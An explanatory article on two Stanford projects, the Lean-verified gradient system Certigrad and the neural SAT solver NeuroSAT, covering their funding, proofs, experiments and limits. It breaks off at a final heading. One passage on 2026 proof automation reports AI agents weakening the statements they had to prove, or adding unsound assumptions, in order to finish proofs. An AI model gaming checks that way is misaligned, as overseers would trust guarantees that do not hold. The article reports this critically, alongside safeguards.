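# Percy Liang's work on verified and learned reasoning: Certigrad and NeuroSAT

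## The people, the funding and the ideas behind the two projects

Certigrad and NeuroSAT are research projects on machine learning and logic. Daniel Selsam, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, was first author of both, and published them between 2017 and 2019 with his advisers Percy Liang and David Dill and, for NeuroSAT, three more co-authors. Selsam, Liang and Dill wrote Certigrad, a machine learning system, in Lean, a proof assistant. People use Lean to write programs, theorems and proofs, and it checks every proof step. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017), they claimed a machine-checked proof that the gradients Certigrad samples are correct on average. A gradient is the set of slopes that a learning algorithm follows to reduce a model's error. They presented the work as the first use of machine-checkable proof in developing a machine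 learning system. NeuroSAT is a neural network for a kind of logic puzzle called a SAT problem. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), Selsam, Lamm and colleagues trained it with one label per puzzle, solvable or not, and claimed that it had learned to find the solutions. They conceded that it was far less reliable than the best existing solvers.

The projects share authors, a funder and an interest in exact reasoning, but they produce that reasoning differently. For Certigrad, people worked out the proof with Lean's help, and Lean checked it. NeuroSAT learned its search procedure in training, without anyone writing one, and there is no guarantee that the procedure works.

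### Who did what

Liang was Selsam's primary adviser and Dill his co-adviser. Both signed Selsam's doctoral thesis, *Neural Networks and the Satisfiability Problem* (2019), in which NeuroSAT is the first of two main results. Its acknowledgments are the most specific record of what the advisers contributed. NeuroSAT's behavior had puzzled its makers for several months, and Selsam wrote that Liang and Dill were "both crucial to designing the experiments" that led to an understanding of it, but he did not distinguish their contributions. Certigrad is not part of the thesis, and its paper gives no indication of who did what except the author order.

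Leonardo de Moura created Lean, and Selsam worked closely with him on it for two years while de Moura was at Microsoft Research. Selsam described theorem proving as a craft still passed on in person "from master to apprentice", and named de Moura as the one who taught him. The Certigrad paper acknowledges discussions with de Moura, and he is a co-author of the NeuroSAT paper, along with Matthew Lamm and Benedikt Bünz of Stanford.

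Lean was much smaller then than it is now. It dates from 2013, and in 2017 the Certigrad authors still called it new and under active development. They had to build the mathematics libraries they needed from scratch. By June 2026 Lean had become the most widely adopted proof assistant ever, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), and mathematicians had built a large library of formal work that others can reuse. De Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, listed his posts as senior principal applied scientist at AWS, Amazon's cloud company, and chief architect of Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean.

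### The safety argument and the grants

The argument that AI software should be proved correct for safety predates Certigrad by two years. In May 2015 Alex Aiken, a computer science professor at Stanford, wrote a proposal for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. In *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, Aiken (2015) began by admitting that the risks of future AI systems are extremely hard to characterize, but some features seemed likely. Their software would be complex, and both writing and justifying it would take advanced mathematics. The systems would also "seem to degrade gracefully" with many kinds of mistake in the code.

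A bug in ordinary software often causes a crash or an obviously wrong answer, so someone looks for it. A learning system with a bug may keep learning, only somewhat worse, and nobody can tell from its behavior that anything is wrong. Aiken concluded that such systems are "all but impossible to verify empirically". The remedy was to state the desired mathematical properties formally, prove that the programs have them, and maintain the proofs as part of the software.

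Selsam, Liang and Dill made the same case two years later in an engineer's terms. A coding mistake that produces wrong gradients can stall learning, but so can noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical instability. Those other causes are so common that developers tend to blame them first. Their example was Theano, a machine learning library then almost a decade old. A user had reported a model whose error kept growing in the middle of training. The Theano team agreed that the likely culprit was a mistake in their own code only after various experiments and comparisons with other systems. When the Certigrad paper appeared, nobody had found the cause or knew which other models it affected. This one case shows that such a bug can survive for a long time in widely used software, but it doesn't show how common such bugs are.

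NeuroSAT had a different purpose. Selsam and colleagues called their main motivation "scientific" and wanted to know how far neural networks can reason precisely and logically. They offered no safety argument for the work, so its main link to AI safety is its funding.

Both papers acknowledge support from the Future of Life Institute, Certigrad under grant 2016-158712 and NeuroSAT under grant 2017-158712. In his thesis, Selsam thanks the institute for a research grant and Aiken for help with the application. The institute's page *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* lists Aiken's project with a recommended amount of $100,813. The project was one of 37 that the institute chose in 2015 to receive a total of about $7 million from Elon Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to its announcement *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

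Aiken's grant therefore probably paid for Certigrad, and perhaps for NeuroSAT too, though none of these documents links the grant number to the project. Liang held his own grant from the same program, worth $255,160, which the Future of Life Institute describes in *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*. It seems a worse fit, because it was for research on making learning algorithms behave predictably when conditions change and detecting their failures as they run. Neither of the two papers credited to it in the institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) concerns proof assistants. One describes a way for a system to answer only when its answer is guaranteed to be correct, and the other a way to estimate a model's error rate from unlabeled data.

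If the inference is right, the project changed its target. Aiken had proposed to verify inference algorithms for probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another. An inference algorithm updates the probabilities in such a model when new observations arrive. Aiken named four of these algorithms (the Junction Tree algorithm, Gibbs sampling, Mean Field and Loopy Belief Propagation) and noted that each has its own notion of correctness and draws on a different area of mathematics. Certigrad instead verified the computation of gradients, which is part of training a model. The method was still to build a library of formal mathematics, write down what the program must do, and prove that the program does it.

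### Liang's stated position

The claims in the two papers belong to all their authors, and they are poor evidence of what Liang in particular thought about verification. Better evidence comes from a grant in his own name. In May 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,337,600 over four years to support Liang and three graduate students in work on AI safety and alignment. Its account of the decision, *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, lists four topics from which he planned to choose at first:

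- robustness against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters a system's inputs in order to make it fail
- verification of the implementation of machine learning systems
- systems that know what they do not know
- the use of natural language to specify rewards and goals

Liang thought researchers could make progress on these topics and check it empirically. He also thought it reasonably likely that the general principles found along the way would bear on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, though Open Philanthropy noted that this would be much harder to evaluate. He also expected the work to clarify how existing research on reliable machine learning relates to those risks, which might draw more and better researchers to work on them.

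The funder, Open Philanthropy, recorded "some disagreements" with Liang over which problems and approaches were most important and promising. It attributed them largely to differing intuitions and could easily imagine coming to agree with him. Its program officer, Daniel Dewey, had already come to share Liang's view on one line of research that he had first doubted. Open Philanthropy did not name the topics in dispute, so we cannot conclude that it was skeptical of verification in particular. The list of four topics is not strong evidence of Liang's priorities either, because he planned to pursue only some of them and to give the whole agenda about a fifth of his research time.

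In a February 2018 interview, Liang said that average accuracy, the usual measure of success, "is not a good interface for AI safety", and asked, "what is one to do with an 80 percent reliable system?" (Marquart 2018, *Transparent and Interpretable AI*). He did not expect a system to be right every time, but he wanted it to indicate when it did not have the answer, for instance when someone asks how many painkillers to take.

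This concern is separate from the one behind Certigrad, and Liang listed the two separately in 2017. A program can compute every gradient correctly and still produce a model that is wrong one time in five, because the data were poor or the model was badly chosen. Verification can rule out mistakes in the code, but not these other causes of failure. In the interview, Liang also said that simulations help with debugging, but that in his view only real-world use can show that a method works. This is compatible with verification, since proving that code does what its developers specified doesn't show that the technique is useful.

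### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant such as Lean combines a programming language, a language for stating theorems and tools for constructing proofs. Selsam and colleagues illustrated its use with a toy problem that goes wrong in an instructive way.

Softplus is a simple function, log(1 + exp x), and the task is to write a program that computes its gradient, which for a function of one variable is just its slope. The developer first writes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do: for every real number x, the program's output equals the gradient of softplus at x. Then comes the program itself. Suppose the developer writes

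1 / (1 + exp x)

This is wrong. It is what one gets by differentiating the logarithm and forgetting to multiply by the slope of the expression inside it.

The developer now tries to prove that the program meets the specification. Lean displays a goal, meaning the statement that remains to be proved, and the developer enters commands called tactics that turn the goal into something simpler. The first tactic unfolds the specification. The second fixes an arbitrary x, and the third replaces the names of the functions with their formulas. The goal is then that 1/(1 + exp x) equals the gradient of log(1 + exp x). A fourth tactic works out that gradient from the known rules for logarithms, exponentials, sums and constants, and leaves this:

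1 / (1 + exp x) = exp x / (1 + exp x)

The proof cannot be completed here because the two sides are equal only at x = 0, where both are one half. At x = π, the left side is about 0.041 and the right side is about 0.959. A programmer who tested the code only at zero would not have noticed the mismatch, but the proof has to hold for every x.

The stuck goal also shows how to fix the program, which should return the goal's right-hand side, exp x/(1 + exp x). Once the developer makes that change, the same sequence of tactics succeeds. The paper points out that the developer could have begun the proof before writing any program, since the proof reveals what the program needs to compute.

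At the end Lean produces a complete formal proof, which a small separate program can check, so people can trust the proof without understanding it. They still have to trust the checker and the specification, because a proof that a program meets the wrong specification is of little use. They also have to trust the axioms, the statements that the proof assumes, which in Certigrad include the gradient rules for logarithms and exponentials.

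### SAT problems and how programs solve them

A SAT problem is the question whether there is any way to set the variables of a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues illustrate NeuroSAT with a very small one:

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x2)

Each of the formula's two brackets is a clause, a list of literals of which at least one must be true. A literal is a variable or its negation, so the formula's two variables give four possible literals. Setting x2 to true satisfies both clauses, whatever x1 is. An assignment that satisfies every clause is called a satisfying assignment. It can be verified quickly, even for a large formula, by checking that each clause contains a true literal.

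Adding a third clause, "not x2", forces x2 to be false. The first clause then requires x1 to be true and the second requires it to be false, so the formula has no solution. Proving this takes an argument rather than an example, and for large formulas the argument can be exponentially longer than the formula.

Computer scientists care about these puzzles because many other problems reduce to them. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that any problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into a SAT problem. Engineers use SAT solvers for hardware and software verification, planning and scheduling, and the best solvers have handled practical problems with millions of variables. SAT was a natural test case for NeuroSAT because a network that learned to solve SAT problems would have learned something about search in general.

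Two ways of searching for a solution matter most for NeuroSAT. Local search starts with a full assignment and changes it step by step to try to reach one that works. It may never find one, and it cannot prove that none exists. Almost all leading solvers use conflict-driven search, or CDCL. It sets variables one after another, follows the consequences of each choice, and at every dead end derives a new clause that keeps it from repeating the mistake.

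If a CDCL solver started on the two-clause formula by setting x2 to false, x1 would have to be both true and false. The solver would then combine the two clauses into a new one, "x2", go back, and set x2 to true. If the third clause, "not x2", were also present, it would contradict the new clause, which would prove that the formula has no solution.

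## Certigrad: a machine-checked proof about sampled gradients

Wrong gradients often begin with a slip in algebra. Selsam and colleagues imagine a developer who needs the average of log N(x; 0, 1), the log density of the standard normal distribution, when x itself comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. To compute it efficiently, the developer derives a formula by hand. In one dimension the result is

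−½ (σ² − μ² + log 2π)

The minus sign before μ² should be a plus. For μ = 1 and σ = 1, the faulty formula gives about −0.92 and the correct one about −1.92. The two agree at μ = 0, so a test there would pass. The error also reverses the slope with respect to μ, which should be −μ but comes out as +μ. During training, this term therefore pushes the mean in the wrong direction.

In the paper's story, a formula in a developer's program has a wrong sign. The program still runs, and the plots are merely disappointing. The developer rules out many other explanations before comparing the formula with a crude sampling estimate. The comparison shows a systematic difference, but the developer still has to reread the algebra to find the error.

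### The theorem

Certigrad trains models that take the form of stochastic computation graphs. Such a graph is a network of operations, some of them random draws, and its loss is the expected sum of the values at its final nodes. Training needs the gradient of that expectation, which is usually too hard to compute exactly. The program therefore runs the graph with random draws and works backward through the operations, a procedure called backpropagation, to get an estimate. Selsam and colleagues proved that Certigrad's estimates are unbiased, meaning that their average equals the true gradient:

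E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the graph, θ is a parameter, and X stands for the values at all the nodes in one random run. The left side is the average output of the backpropagation program, and the right side is the gradient of the average cost. The actual system handles many parameters at once and works with arrays as well as single numbers.

A simple example is a graph that draws z from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and whose loss is z². The average loss is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. We can write z = θ + ε, where ε is a standard normal draw that does not depend on θ. For a given ε, the slope of the loss with respect to θ is 2(θ + ε). At θ = 3, a draw of ε = 0.5 gives 7 and a draw of ε = −1.2 gives 3.6. Neither equals the true gradient of 6, but the estimates average 6 because ε averages zero.

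This property is easy to lose when a parameter affects the odds of a random event. *ADEV* (Lew, Huot and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. The loss is 0 for heads and −θ/2 for tails, so the expected loss is −θ(1 − θ)/2, which is lowest at θ = ½. Ordinary automatic differentiation ignores the effect of θ on the coin and returns −(1 − θ)/2 on average. That is negative for every θ between 0 and 1, so training keeps increasing θ well past the best value.

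### One definition for proving and for sampling

The theorem is about integrals, but the program calls a random number generator. If developers described the distributions separately for each, the proof could be about one distribution while the program sampled from another. Selsam and colleagues avoided this by using a single data type for both. It offers three ways to build a distribution: draw from a primitive distribution such as the normal, return a fixed value, or feed the result of one distribution into another.

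Two functions interpret the same object. E gives expected values. For a primitive draw, it integrates the density times the function of interest, and for a combination, it nests one expectation inside another. The function "run" takes a random number generator and returns a sample. The authors proved their theorem about E and sampled with "run".

The correspondence depends on each primitive distribution's sampling procedure matching its density. The definition pairs the two but doesn't require them to match. If someone paired the normal density with a faulty sampler, every proof would still go through, but the gradients could be biased. Certigrad could in principle have built all its distributions from uniform random numbers, but it uses these primitives for convenience.

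### The four preconditions

The equation does not hold for every graph. The final theorem has four preconditions:

- The graph is well formed: each node has a unique identifier, and each final node holds a single number.
- Gradients exist: certain nodes, which depend on the graph's structure, are differentiable whatever the random draws turn out to be.
- Integrals exist: every function that the theorem integrates is in fact integrable.
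- Differentiation under the integral is allowed: the gradient of an average can be computed by differentiating inside the average.

The last condition can fail even in simple models. *Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a uniform distribution between θ − 1 and θ + 1. A common estimator multiplies the cost by the slope of the log density with respect to θ. Inside the interval the density is always ½, so the slope and every estimate are zero. But changing θ shifts the whole interval, so if the cost is the sampled value z, its average is θ and the true gradient is 1.

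According to Lew and colleagues, machine learning papers on gradient estimation often don't state such conditions. Lee and colleagues checked a related condition in eight published examples for Pyro, a system for writing probabilistic models. A Pyro user writes a model and a "guide", a family of distributions for approximating the model's answer. The condition is that the guide must never produce a value the model rules out. In a Bayesian regression example from Pyro's website, the model drew a noise level between 0 and 10, but the guide drew it from a normal distribution, which can produce negative values. As a result, the quantity to be minimized was undefined.

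The automatic check also rejected a topic model, which turned out to be a valid program for a different algorithm. It verified the other six, and no example took more than five seconds. Eight examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a theorem is little help to users who don't check its preconditions.

Selsam and colleagues knew of this problem and wrote a program that tries to prove all four preconditions for a particular model. They used it on the model in their experiment. No such program can succeed in every case, because some of the conditions are undecidable in general. The researchers expected most practical models to satisfy the conditions for simple reasons.

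A theorem can also be true but useless because nothing can meet one of its preconditions. In *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean*, Shahin (2026) ran a tool that returns a derivative, a proof, and the conditions under which the derivative is valid. For one of 500 randomly generated functions, the conditions required a product with the factor 84 + (−84) to be nonzero.

### How the proof shaped the program

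The authors started the proof almost as soon as they had drafted the specification, using a placeholder program that returned zero. They then used the state of the proof to decide what code to write. When the proof needed induction on some data structure, they made the program recurse on that structure. When a branch had to return a value with a given expectation, they worked backward to find the value. They also found missing preconditions this way.

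The first working version was as simple as possible. It computed the gradient for one parameter at a time and stored no intermediate results. Once they had proved it correct, they wrote a faster version that handled several parameters together and reused stored results, and set out to prove the two versions equivalent. The new code was short and simple, but it contained two mistakes, one conceptual and one syntactic. Both blocked the proof, and they could see from the failed attempt how to fix them.

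The authors also verified two transformations that turn a simple model into one that is better for training. The first, the step from z to θ + ε, replaces a normal draw that depends on parameters with a standard normal draw that is then scaled and shifted. This can make the gradient estimate much less noisy. In the z² example, z²(z − θ) and 2(θ + ε) are both unbiased estimates of the gradient, but at θ = 3 the standard deviation is about 15 for the first and 2 for the second. The other transformation replaces a sampled measure of the distance between two normal distributions with an exact formula, which is the kind of algebra that went wrong in the sign example. Both transformations are proved in general, so a user can write the simple model and let Certigrad derive the better one.

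They applied both transformations to a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a few random numbers and reconstructs it. They trained the model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in both Certigrad and Google's TensorFlow, using two CPU cores for each. The loss fell at the same rate in both, but Certigrad took 7% longer per epoch, or pass through the data.

This is good evidence that a proof need not slow a program down, since Lean checks it once during development and not while the program runs. It is weaker evidence about Certigrad's speed in general, because most training time goes to multiplying matrices, which Certigrad does with Eigen, an existing optimized library. The test also used only one small model and no GPU.

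### Does proving expose every error?

Selsam and colleagues claimed that the process exposes all implementation errors, because any error would make the proof fail. This is true only for the code that the theorem covers, and only if "error" means a departure from the specification.

The main theorem covers backpropagation, and further theorems cover the transformations. The paper describes no theorem about the routine that updates the parameters, where a wrong sign would make the loss rise instead of fall. The main theorem also constrains only the average of the gradients the program returns. In the z² example, a program that returned 2(θ + ε) + 1,000,000ε would satisfy the theorem because ε averages zero, but its gradients would be far too noisy for training.

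The two bugs show that proving can catch real mistakes, but the authors did not compare it with testing to see which catches more. They report that, in hindsight, they had removed every bug long before they finished the proof, when many lemmas were still unproved and some axioms were still unsound. The last and most rigorous stage therefore found no more bugs in the code, which supports their suggestion that developers could get much of the benefit from a partial proof.

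### What the proof takes on trust

**The axioms.** Certigrad assumes the real numbers, integration and the basic gradient rules instead of constructing them. One false axiom is enough to ruin this. Suppose a developer assumes that x/x = 1 for every x and forgets to exclude zero. Then

0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1

and from 0 = 1 one can prove anything, including that a broken program is correct. The authors at first left out integrability conditions on purpose, and argued that a developer who isn't trying to cheat is very unlikely to exploit such a gap by accident. They later repaired the axioms so that they could fully trust the proofs. This added the last two of the four preconditions but changed nothing in the program.

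Developers no longer need to assume this mathematics. The online book *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* contains gradient proofs for the common kinds of neural network layer, derived from the definition of the derivative in Lean's mathematical library. The proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms.

Certigrad's theorem is about real numbers with infinite precision, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Selsam, Liang and Dill replied that rounding errors are well understood, that one could in principle rule them out too, and that they differ in kind from the mistakes Certigrad targets.

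*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean framework for building, training and checking neural networks. It defines 32-bit floating-point arithmetic bit by bit and proves how the basic operations relate to rounded real arithmetic. It also proves that backpropagation computes the exact derivative of a graph over the real numbers, provided that the derivative rule for each operation is correct. That theorem is about graphs without random draws, so it does not replace Certigrad's.

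Explicit arithmetic can be very slow. In one of George and colleagues' tests, a training stage that took 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python took about 1,212 seconds with the Lean-defined arithmetic. Proved bounds on rounding error can also be very loose. For a small digit classifier in *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, the proved bound on drift in the network's raw outputs is 5,100, while the measured drift was 0.000016.

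The theorem applies to the running program only if the operations in Eigen, the matrix library, match the ones in the proof. The authors replied that developers who want more assurance could verify the library as well. TorchLean has the same gap when it uses external GPU code, which LeanDojo's *TorchLean* page describes as "a trust boundary, outside the Lean proofs".

Lean cannot check whether a program's specification states what its developers meant. Selsam and colleagues claimed only that the program has no errors relative to its specification. To guard against a mistaken specification, they made the definitions recognizable to anyone who knows the ordinary mathematics of these graphs, so that a reader can compare the formal statement with the equation it stands for. This seems reasonable for a one-line theorem, though it still depends on a careful reader.

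### Correct gradients and good models

Even a perfect implementation of the theorem can fail to train. In the z² example, the average gradient is 2θ, and each training step subtracts, on average, a multiple of it from θ. If the multiple is 0.1, θ shrinks by a fifth at each step. If it is 1.5, θ becomes −2θ, then 4θ, then −8θ, and the loss keeps growing even though every gradient is correct on average.

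Convergence requires a separate theorem, with assumptions about step sizes and the shape of the loss. *ProofLoom* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that translates published convergence proofs for such training algorithms into Lean.

Claims about a trained model's behavior require another kind of proof. George and colleagues trained a simple classifier that labeled 349 of 360 test digits correctly. For 318 of them, a checker written in Lean confirmed that changing every input feature by up to 0.02 could not change the classifier's answer. This guarantee does not depend on the gradients used in training, so it would hold for the same classifier however it was produced.

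### The cost of the proofs

Selsam and colleagues wrote that their method "increased the overall workload substantially", though they found the work less mentally demanding because Lean kept track of how the parts fit together. They did not report how many hours the work took. In 2026, several groups reported that AI models can do much of this work.

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) is the closest case to Certigrad. Kernels are the small programs that do the numerical work on a GPU, and TorchLean leaves them unproved. Browne and colleagues had AI agents write kernels for 30 basic neural network operations and prove in Lean that each matched a TorchLean specification in 32-bit arithmetic. A separate tool checked that parallel threads could not interfere with one another.

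| Model | Proved equivalent | Also proved thread-safe | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 of 30 | 22 of 30 | about 9 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 of 30 | 11 of 30 | about 14 hours |

The proofs caught mistakes that do not show up in real-number arithmetic. One of Opus 5's kernels returned negative zero where the specification required positive zero, and the model corrected it after the proof failed.

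The Lean proofs are about a sequential translation of each kernel, so a mistake in the translator could invalidate the results. The proofs also assume that both sides use the same routine for functions such as the exponential. Browne and colleagues ran each model once, on operations that their translator could handle. The running times exclude the human work of building the system.

Reports from other kinds of software point the same way:

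- *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a compiler proof that took about 96 hours of AI-assisted work, against several months by experts for a comparable one. The AI followed a known proof strategy, however, and nobody logged the human hours.
- Two researchers verified xv6, a small operating system kernel, with AI agents for less than $3,000 in subscriptions plus the cost of cloud machines, as they report in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). They wrote 6,058 prompts along the way, so it was hardly effortless.
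- In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent proved a library correct again under specifications that it could not change. It needed 27,993 lines of proof where people had needed 33,502, although the paper warns that shorter proofs are not necessarily better.

Fixing the specifications in advance matters. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found in case studies on scientific software that agents tended to weaken the statement they had to prove, or add unsound assumptions, when that let them complete the proof. The paper recommends that experts control and audit the specification and leave local proof work to the agents. Browne and colleagues guarded against similar problems by using fixed programs, rather than the AI, to produce the statements to prove, and by automatically rejecting any proof that used extra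 axioms.

AI has therefore probably removed much of the labor of writing proofs like Certigrad's. The amount is unknown, since none of these groups repeated Certigrad and its authors didn't report how many hours the proof took. People still have to choose the theorem and check that its assumptions are true. That was a real part of the work on Certigrad, because its authors had to try several ways of representing the mathematics before they could state the theorem.

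## NeuroSAT: an experiment in learning to search from yes-or-no labels

Selsam and colleagues used NeuroSAT to study how far neural networks can reason precisely. Specifically, they tested whether a network can learn to solve SAT problems if its training examples show only whether each problem has a solution. They called this form of training single-bit supervision. The network never sees a solution in training, or any step towards one.

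### Clauses, literals and messages

NeuroSAT is a message-passing network. It runs on a graph and repeatedly updates a vector of 128 numbers at each node, using the vectors of the node's neighbors. The graph has one node for each literal and one for each clause. One kind of edge joins each literal to every clause that contains it, and another joins each literal to its negation. All literals start with the same vector, and so do all clauses.

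Each round has two steps. The clauses update first, and then the literals:

c ← C_update(c, sum of L_msg(ℓ) over the literals ℓ in c)

ℓ ← L_update(ℓ, sum of C_msg(c) over the clauses c that contain ℓ, not ℓ)

Here c and ℓ are the vectors of a clause and a literal. The two "msg" functions turn a vector into a message, and the two "update" functions combine incoming messages with the node's current state, which includes a memory that lasts from round to round. All four are small neural networks, and training sets their parameters.

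For the formula (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x2), each clause gets messages from its two literals in the first step. In the second, x2 gets messages from both clauses, x1 and "not x1" get one each, and "not x2" gets none because no clause contains it. After one round, the vectors of x2 and "not x2" differ. The last term in the literal update, the vector of the negation, is the only link between these two nodes. Without it, the network could not represent that they are opposites.

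After the last round, a fifth function turns each literal's vector into one number, which the paper calls the literal's vote. The network averages the votes and answers "solvable" if the average is positive or "unsolvable" if it is negative. An average further from zero means more confidence. An average of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 88% that the problem has a solution. Training adjusts all the functions to bring these probabilities closer to the labels.

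The design guarantees that some irrelevant changes cannot affect the answer. Renaming the variables or reordering the clauses sends the same messages to the same nodes, since a sum does not depend on order. Swapping x1 and "not x1" throughout makes the two literals trade places in the graph, but the network treats positive and negated literals alike, so the average vote stays the same. One trained network can also run on problems of any size, because its functions apply to one node at a time and a sum can have any number of terms.

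Because of this symmetry, the vectors sometimes cannot indicate which literals should be true. For example, the formula (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2) is easy to solve by giving the two variables different values. But each of its four literals appears in exactly one clause, and both clauses have two literals, so all four literals keep identical vectors in every round, apart from rounding errors. Large random formulas rarely have such a perfect symmetry.

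In his thesis, Selsam noted other limitations of NeuroSAT. If a formula has two parts that share no variables, one unsolvable part makes the whole formula unsolvable. The network cannot learn this rule in general, because no messages pass between the parts and the final average mixes their votes. Taking the lowest vote instead of the average would fix the mixing, but such a network was harder to train. In practice, a quick preprocessing step can separate the parts.

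### Twin problems that differ in one literal

A network trained on carelessly chosen problems could do well without reasoning. For example, random formulas with more clauses are more often unsolvable, so the network might learn to count clauses. Selsam and colleagues designed their training data, which they called SR(n), to rule out such shortcuts.

To make a pair of problems with n variables, their program adds random clauses one at a time. For each clause, it picks a few variables, a little over four on average, and negates each with probability one half. After each addition, it runs MiniSat, an established SAT solver, and stops once the formula has no solution. That formula is the unsolvable half of the pair. To make the solvable half, the program flips one literal in the last clause, from x to "not x" or the reverse.

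The flip always works because the formula had a satisfying assignment before the last clause was added. That assignment must make every literal in the last clause false, or the formula would still be satisfiable. Flipping any one of those literals makes it true, so the old assignment then satisfies the whole formula.

The two problems have the same number of clauses, with the same variables in each clause. With 40 variables, they have about 200 clauses and differ in one literal out of roughly a thousand. An LSTM, a standard network for sequences, was given a plain encoding of the clauses and could not get above 50%, the accuracy of guessing, even on the problems it was trained on.

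The labels all came from MiniSat, so NeuroSAT learned from problems that an existing solver could already handle. The problems were still not trivial, since MiniSat makes over a hundred elementary inferences and jumps back from dead ends almost ten times on an average 40-variable problem. Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of problems with 10 to 40 variables, running it for 26 rounds on each.

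### Finding the solution in the vectors

On new 40-variable problems, also with 26 rounds, NeuroSAT answered correctly 85% of the time. It was right on 96% of the unsolvable problems but only 73% of the solvable ones.

On a typical solvable problem, almost every literal's vote was weakly negative for several rounds. A few scattered votes then turned positive, too few to change the average. Within a round or two, nearly all the votes became strongly positive, and after that they hardly changed. When the network answered "unsolvable", the votes stayed weakly negative for as long as it ran, so it never gave that answer with confidence.

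This looks like a search that reports success only when it has found a solution. To test the idea, the researchers looked for the solution itself. The votes sometimes encoded it, but not reliably, so they examined the full literal vectors. When they plotted these in two dimensions, the solution's true and false literals were mixed together before the shift and formed two separate clusters after it.

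Their decoding method uses these clusters. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides the literal vectors into two groups with centers Δ1 and Δ2. For each variable x, the method then checks whether

‖x − Δ1‖² + ‖not x − Δ2‖² < ‖x − Δ2‖² + ‖not x − Δ1‖²

The method checks whether x fits better in the first group and its negation in the second, or the other way round. This sorts the variables into two sets. Either set could be the true one, so the method tries both possibilities and checks each against the clauses. It found a solution for 70% of the solvable problems, nearly as many as the 73% that the network classified as solvable.

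The network must have done nearly all the work of finding the assignment before the decoder ran. The decoder tries only two of the roughly one trillion possible assignments to forty variables, and no one fitted it to known solutions.

NeuroSAT solved many of the problems it had first failed on when it ran for more rounds. In his thesis, Selsam shows a problem that NeuroSAT had not solved after 26 rounds but solved after about 150. With 1,000 rounds it solved almost all the solvable 40-variable problems, though it had never run for more than 26 rounds in training.

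The thesis also describes how the network's candidate assignments changed before it reached a solution. Selsam decoded an assignment after every round and compared it with the previous one. The share of satisfied clauses almost always rose, and the number of variables that changed almost always fell. He likened this to simulated annealing, a form of local search that makes bold changes at first and more cautious ones later. Such a search can get stuck at an assignment that satisfies most clauses but can't be improved by any small change. Selsam suggested giving the network a source of randomness to help it escape.

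Yolcu and Póczos, in *Learning Local Search Heuristics for Boolean Satisfiability*, similarly interpret the results as evidence that training had produced a local search algorithm. The decoded candidates support this interpretation, but they show only the network's behavior and do not explain how its learned functions produce it.

### Larger problems and small graphs

The next tests used problems unlike those in training. With 200 variables there are 2¹⁶⁰ times as many possible assignments as with 40. NeuroSAT solved under 10% of the solvable 200-variable problems when it ran for 26 rounds, as in training, and 25% when it ran for four times as many. This gain is hard to explain if the network had only memorized patterns in small formulas. But the success rate leveled off well below 100%, which fits Selsam's account of a search that gets stuck.

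Selsam and colleagues also tried four kinds of puzzle about graphs:

- coloring the nodes with a given number of colors so that no two neighbors match
- finding a clique, a group of nodes that are all connected to one another
- finding a dominating set, a group such that every other node has a neighbor in it
- finding a vertex cover, a group that touches every edge

They generated 600 graphs from six random models and made 12 puzzles from each graph, varying the number of colors or the size of the group. Of the resulting 7,200 SAT problems, they kept the 4,888 that had solutions. NeuroSAT ran for 512 rounds on each and solved 85%. It had not been trained on graph puzzles, and these problems averaged over two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable random problems.

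The graphs were tiny, with ten nodes and an average of 17 edges. A program that worked directly on the graph would have at most 252 groups of nodes to check for the clique, dominating set and vertex cover puzzles, and fewer than ten million colorings to check even with five colors. NeuroSAT had a harder task because it received only the clauses, not the graph or the rules of the puzzle. The test is therefore better evidence that the learned procedure carries over to new kinds of formula than that it can solve hard ones.

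The paper compares NeuroSAT with survey propagation, a hand-designed algorithm that also passes messages between literals and clauses. On its own, survey propagation solved none of the 4,888 problems. The paper concludes that NeuroSAT had not simply learned to approximate it, which seems right. But the comparison is a weak measure of NeuroSAT's strength. Survey propagation is known for its success on a particular kind of random formula, and a reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), a machine learning conference, called it one of the strongest local search solvers for random problems with three literals per clause. It does not do well on structured graph puzzles like the ones in this test.

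Ordinary local search would have been a more informative comparison. Yolcu and Póczos describe a classic example, WalkSAT, which starts with a random assignment, picks an unsatisfied clause, and changes one variable in it. It usually chooses the variable whose change would break the fewest satisfied clauses, but sometimes chooses at random. If WalkSAT had solved nearly all the graph problems in a few hundred changes, we would know that NeuroSAT had learned a working but mediocre search. The 85% would be much more impressive if WalkSAT had often failed.

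Yolcu and Póczos compared a generic heuristic of this kind with their own network, which chooses the variable to change within a conventional local search. They tested the network on the same four kinds of graph puzzle and on random formulas. It needed fewer steps than the heuristic, but each step took more computation. They noted that the test problems were not particularly difficult for the best solvers.

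### A solution can be checked, but "unsolvable" cannot

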